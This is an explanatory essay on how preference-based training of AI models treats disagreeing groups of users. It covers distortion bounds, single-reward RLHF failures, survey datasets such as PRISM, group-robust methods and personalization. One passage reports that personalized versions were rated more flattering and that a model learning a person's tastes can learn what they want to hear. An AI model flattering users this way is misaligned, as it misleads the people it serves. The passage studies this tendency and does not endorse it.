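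A developer can detect hidden disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that give each answer a range of scores instead of a single score. They used a dataset in which raters had judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores in the helpfulness half and 77% in the harmlessness half, but only 53% when the halves were combined. A drop like this can reveal disagreement, but it doesn't identify who disagrees or why.

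### How much welfare training can lose

In practice, people don't always choose the answer they like better, and their inconsistency carries some information about how much they care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each user values every answer between 0 and 1 and prefers answer x to answer y with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

Here u is the value to that user, and β measures how consistently people choose. Suppose each member of the majority values A at 0.2 and B at 0, while each member of the minority values A at 0 and B at 1. The average value is 0.14 for A and 0.30 for B. With β = 2, A gets 45% of the votes and loses, because people who barely care often vote against their own preference. With β = 5, A gets 51% and wins, and with β = 10 it gets 62%, because votes depend less on strength of feeling when people choose more consistently.

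Gölz and colleagues define distortion as the best achievable average welfare divided by the average welfare that training achieves. Choosing A in this example gives a distortion of 0.30/0.14, or 2.1. They prove that when each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. For large β, ordinary training on a single score can do at least twice as badly as this limit. Developers usually also keep the model close to its starting version during training, and then the worst case can grow exponentially with β.

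Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in head-to-head votes, meets the limit. But in the example with β = 5 it would still give everyone A, since A wins the vote. Meeting the limit protects average welfare in the worst case but doesn't guarantee anything for any particular minority. These worst-case results also don't measure how much welfare any real assistant loses.

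### The argument against a single reward

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) argue in *MaxMin-RLHF* that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can't represent groups with conflicting preferences if it uses a single reward model. They prove a minimum for how far a group's result under a single reward falls short of the best it could get. This minimum rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks.

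They then had GPT-4 play the users in two groups with conflicting tastes, trained one reward model on everyone's choices, and checked how often it predicted each group's choices.

| Majority users per minority user | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 | 72% | 42% |

With a ten-to-one majority, the model preferred the answer that the minority liked less 58% of the time, so choosing at random would have served the minority better. The loss was already severe at two to one. Recommenders that favour popular films have a similar bias, but the minority's films stay in the catalogue. The simulation made the problem as clear-cut as possible because all the users in a group wanted the same thing. Real groups may differ less from each other and have more disagreement within them.

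### What surveys find between and within groups

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues released the first large public dataset linking people's backgrounds to their ratings of live AI conversations. In late 2023, they recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who rated answers from 21 models. The sample included about 300 people each from the United States and Britain, chosen to resemble the census. Among the Americans, the most popular model would have been chosen over three random rivals only 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and another ranked seven places higher in Africa. But samples of 100 people gave very noisy rankings, so some of these shifts may be due to chance.

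Kirk and colleagues also tested what happens when a small panel picks one model for everybody. Panels of 100 white Americans chose models that suited the whole US sample slightly better than those chosen by representative panels, but suited non-white participants less well. A developer who looked only at the overall average would have preferred the all-white panels.

A much larger study found that preferences among models differed more by age than by politics or ethnicity. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk to two unnamed models at once and choose between them. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged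 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 or over. Ranks can exaggerate differences, because many lower-placed models were too close to tell apart. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first both overall and among older people in each country, so groups with different preferences don't always need different models.

Rankings of whole models reveal little about which qualities people want. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) instead asked 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, to choose among answers to everyday requests that expressed different values. For example, one reply to someone grieving might draw on faith while another offers secular comfort. In every country the average was close to the middle, but many people leaned clearly towards each combination of values. The 21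 language models tested varied far less. When they wrote in English, nearly all their answers leaned secular and towards self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) links people's wishes most consistently to gender, education and cultural region. People with a graduate or professional degree were more likely to ask for truthfulness and prudence, and less likely to ask for politeness or friendship. The regression coefficients were between 0.07 and 0.12, or differences of 7 to 12 percentage points if the model was linear.

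A 20-point difference between two groups is a poor guide to what individuals prefer, even though it would look large in a survey report. Suppose 60% of older users and 40% of younger users prefer tables, and the two groups are equally large. One default for everyone would suit half the users, and choosing by age would suit 60%. Asking each person would suit nearly everyone.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared public preferences with the company's published principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked answers to sensitive requests, and an AI model ranked the same answers according to those principles. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. An average of 80% could mean that everyone disagreed with a fifth of the model's rankings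 or that a fifth of people disagreed with all of them, and the two cases call for different remedies. OpenAI acknowledges that no single default will satisfy everyone.

The *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, from the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, is broader, covering more than 6,000 people in 70 countries over seven rounds. The questions cover how people use AI and whether they trust it, so the results are useful background but can't show which answer somebody would choose.

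### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues propose training an assistant for whichever group of users it serves worst. Their method starts with several reward models and assigns each user to the one that best predicts that user's choices. It then retrains each reward model on the choices of the users assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. At each step of training the assistant, it improves the answers for the group with the lowest score. The developer has to decide how many groups there are but doesn't have to define them beforehand.

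In three tests, GPT-4 judged how often the new model's answers were better than the original model's for each group. With a single reward and ten majority users for each minority user, the minority's figure was 45% to 46%. With the new method, it was 56% to 60%, and the majority's figure did not fall. But the new method apparently learned from equal numbers of users in each group. It improved the second group's figure by only 2 to 8 points over a single reward trained on equal numbers. Each test used 50 prompts, so one answer could change a figure by two points.

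A rule that considers only the worst-off group can also impose large losses on everyone else. If 99 people would each gain 4 from a change and one would lose 5, the rule blocks the change and gives up a net gain of 391. It also rewards groups that exaggerate their dissatisfaction. The rule is easiest to defend when everyone has to get the same answer, as with a report that a whole Slack channel reads, and when the harm is serious, as when some members can't read the report's format at all.

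### Different answers for different groups

An assistant that talks to people separately can often avoid the conflict by giving different groups different styles. But people belong to several groups at once, and ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, most with too few members to study. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) found a way to train one model that takes account of a user's groups and gives each overlapping group a guarantee, without learning every combination separately.

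The researchers tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. For each person, the method used only one simulated choice between two coffees, and the researchers measured welfare with ratings they had held back. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, meaning that its best fixed mix would have given it 8% more welfare than it got. Under Nash learning, which gave everybody the same mix, the distortion was 1.28, or 28% more welfare. The method did better, but choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among the possible answers to a question.

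The developer has to name the groups in advance, so the method can't protect people whose shared need nobody has noticed. Naming a group also doesn't ensure that there is enough data about it. The total sample needed for a given accuracy is inversely proportional to the group's share of users, so a group that makes up 0.1% of users requires a sample about 500 times as large as a group that makes up half.

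Even large surveys can have little data on each group once researchers divide them up. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses votes from Petrova and colleagues' project to compare 15 models. The largest ethnic group supplied 14,266 votes and the smallest 1,392. Fifteen models make 105 pairs, so the smallest group had about 13 votes per pair if they were evenly spread. If opinion were evenly split, 13 votes would still divide 9 to 4 or more lopsidedly over a quarter of the time. Partial pooling would make such estimates steadier by pulling them toward the average, but it would also understate how much unusual groups differ.

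Stereotyping is a separate problem, and more data doesn't remove it. In the example about age and tables, 40% of older users would get tables because of what other people their age like. Some would also resent an assistant that guessed their age to choose a format.

### Adapting to each person

A developer can instead learn from each person's own choices. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries to compare four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which. One had learned from everybody's earlier ratings, and another had also learned each participant's own tastes. The third was a generic model, and the fourth was a generic model with a description of the user in its instructions.

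| Version | Rating compared with the generic model, out of 100 | Chosen as best opening answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings and the user's own | +5.8 | 32% |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | +4.3 | 29% |
| Generic | – | 22% |
| Generic, with a description of the user | −3.6 | 18% |

Most of the improvement came from training on a varied group of people, and learning individual tastes added only about 1.5 points. That small gain may understate what personalization can do, because the ratings were two years old and, according to Zhang and colleagues, the median PRISM participant had supplied only 19 comparisons. An assistant that someone uses every day could learn much more.

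Descriptions did poorly partly because the answers based on them were the shortest, and people strongly preferred longer ones. After adjusting for length, the descriptions no longer made a significant difference to which model people ranked first. But the kind of description seems to have mattered. The average rating was 52 when the description contained only demographic details such as age, gender and employment, and 59 when it also summarized the person's own preferences and past conversations. This difference fits the view that demographic details are a weak substitute for asking, although the comparison wasn't a test of stereotyping.

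A second part of PRISM-X supports the same conclusion. GPT-4o received each participant's demographic details, stated values and wishes for AI, then read that person's conversations and predicted which chatbot they had liked best. It was right 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time. The simulated users were also much more alike than the real ones, which is a reason for caution about experiments, such as Chakraborty and colleagues', in which a model simulates every user.

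The main danger of adapting to individuals is that the assistant may simply echo them. In PRISM-X, an AI grader scored the two trained versions half a point more flattering than the others on a ten-point scale, and 0.6 points more inclined to act like a friend. With length and other traits held constant, people's ratings were 2.3 points higher for each extra point of flattery. The AI grader's figures combine the two trained versions, so they can't show that personalization itself increased flattery. It could do so, because a model that learns one person's tastes can also learn what that person wants to hear, as happened with the vulnerable simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

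Participants preferred methods that let them take part. On average, they rated the acceptability of methods based on stated preferences and ratings at 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that inferred preferences from things like demographics or chat history. Preferences also seem stable enough to be worth recording. When participants were shown what they had written about AI two years earlier, 92% agreed it still reflected their views. For a simple preference, such as whether a user likes tables or lists, an assistant can ask once and keep the answer in personal memory.

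### Offering a range of answers

When an assistant doesn't know what someone prefers, it could offer several answers, but generating more of them isn't enough to cover a range of values. Zhang and colleagues found that when models produced four independent answers, on average only 15% of the sets included one with traditional values, and 30% included one that emphasized security. When the researchers asked for four answers representing diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%.

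Deliberately varying the answers also improved what models could learn. The researchers trained models towards particular values and had an AI judge compare them with the originals. Models trained on independently generated answers won about as often as chance would predict, while those trained on deliberately varied answers won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. Raters can't express a preference for an answer they aren't shown, so some apparent agreement in earlier data may come from a lack of choice.

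The study measured how varied the answers were and how useful that variety was for training, not whether users of an assistant were happier with four answers than one. Reading four replies takes time, and even the varied sets often left out a value that many people hold. The model also determines which differences users see. Its replies might include both religious and secular views but all be tables, so none would be useful to someone with a screen reader. When the choice is only about style, a single answer with a short offer to change the format would probably serve most people better.

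### A minority's tastes and a minority's claims

If 30% of users prefer lists, an assistant has good reason to give them lists. But if 30% wrongly believe that a museum is open on Mondays, the assistant shouldn't personalize the opening hours, offer a range of them, or favor what the worst-off group believes they are.

People seem to accept this distinction in principle. In the original PRISM survey, participants rated the importance of qualities such as factual accuracy and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with fairly little disagreement. They rated the importance of a model reflecting their values at 54 on average, and their answers varied widely.

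Petrova and colleagues cite research that people giving feedback on answers pay too little attention to factual errors and more to whether an answer shares their position, and that they favour assertive answers. A user who votes for an answer about a herbal remedy may therefore like its friendly tone and also wrongly believe that the remedy works. An assistant can adopt that tone for the user while still explaining that the remedy failed in trials. For this to work, the developer has to collect judgements of accuracy separately, from people or sources that can verify it.

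Sometimes a small minority has the only good evidence. Suppose an update stops screen readers from reading tables correctly, and 1% of users rely on screen readers. The other 99% would report no problem whether or not the fault existed, so their silence is not evidence against it. Three or four independent reports from screen-reader users could be enough to establish the fault, even though a vote of all users would go 99 to 1 against it.
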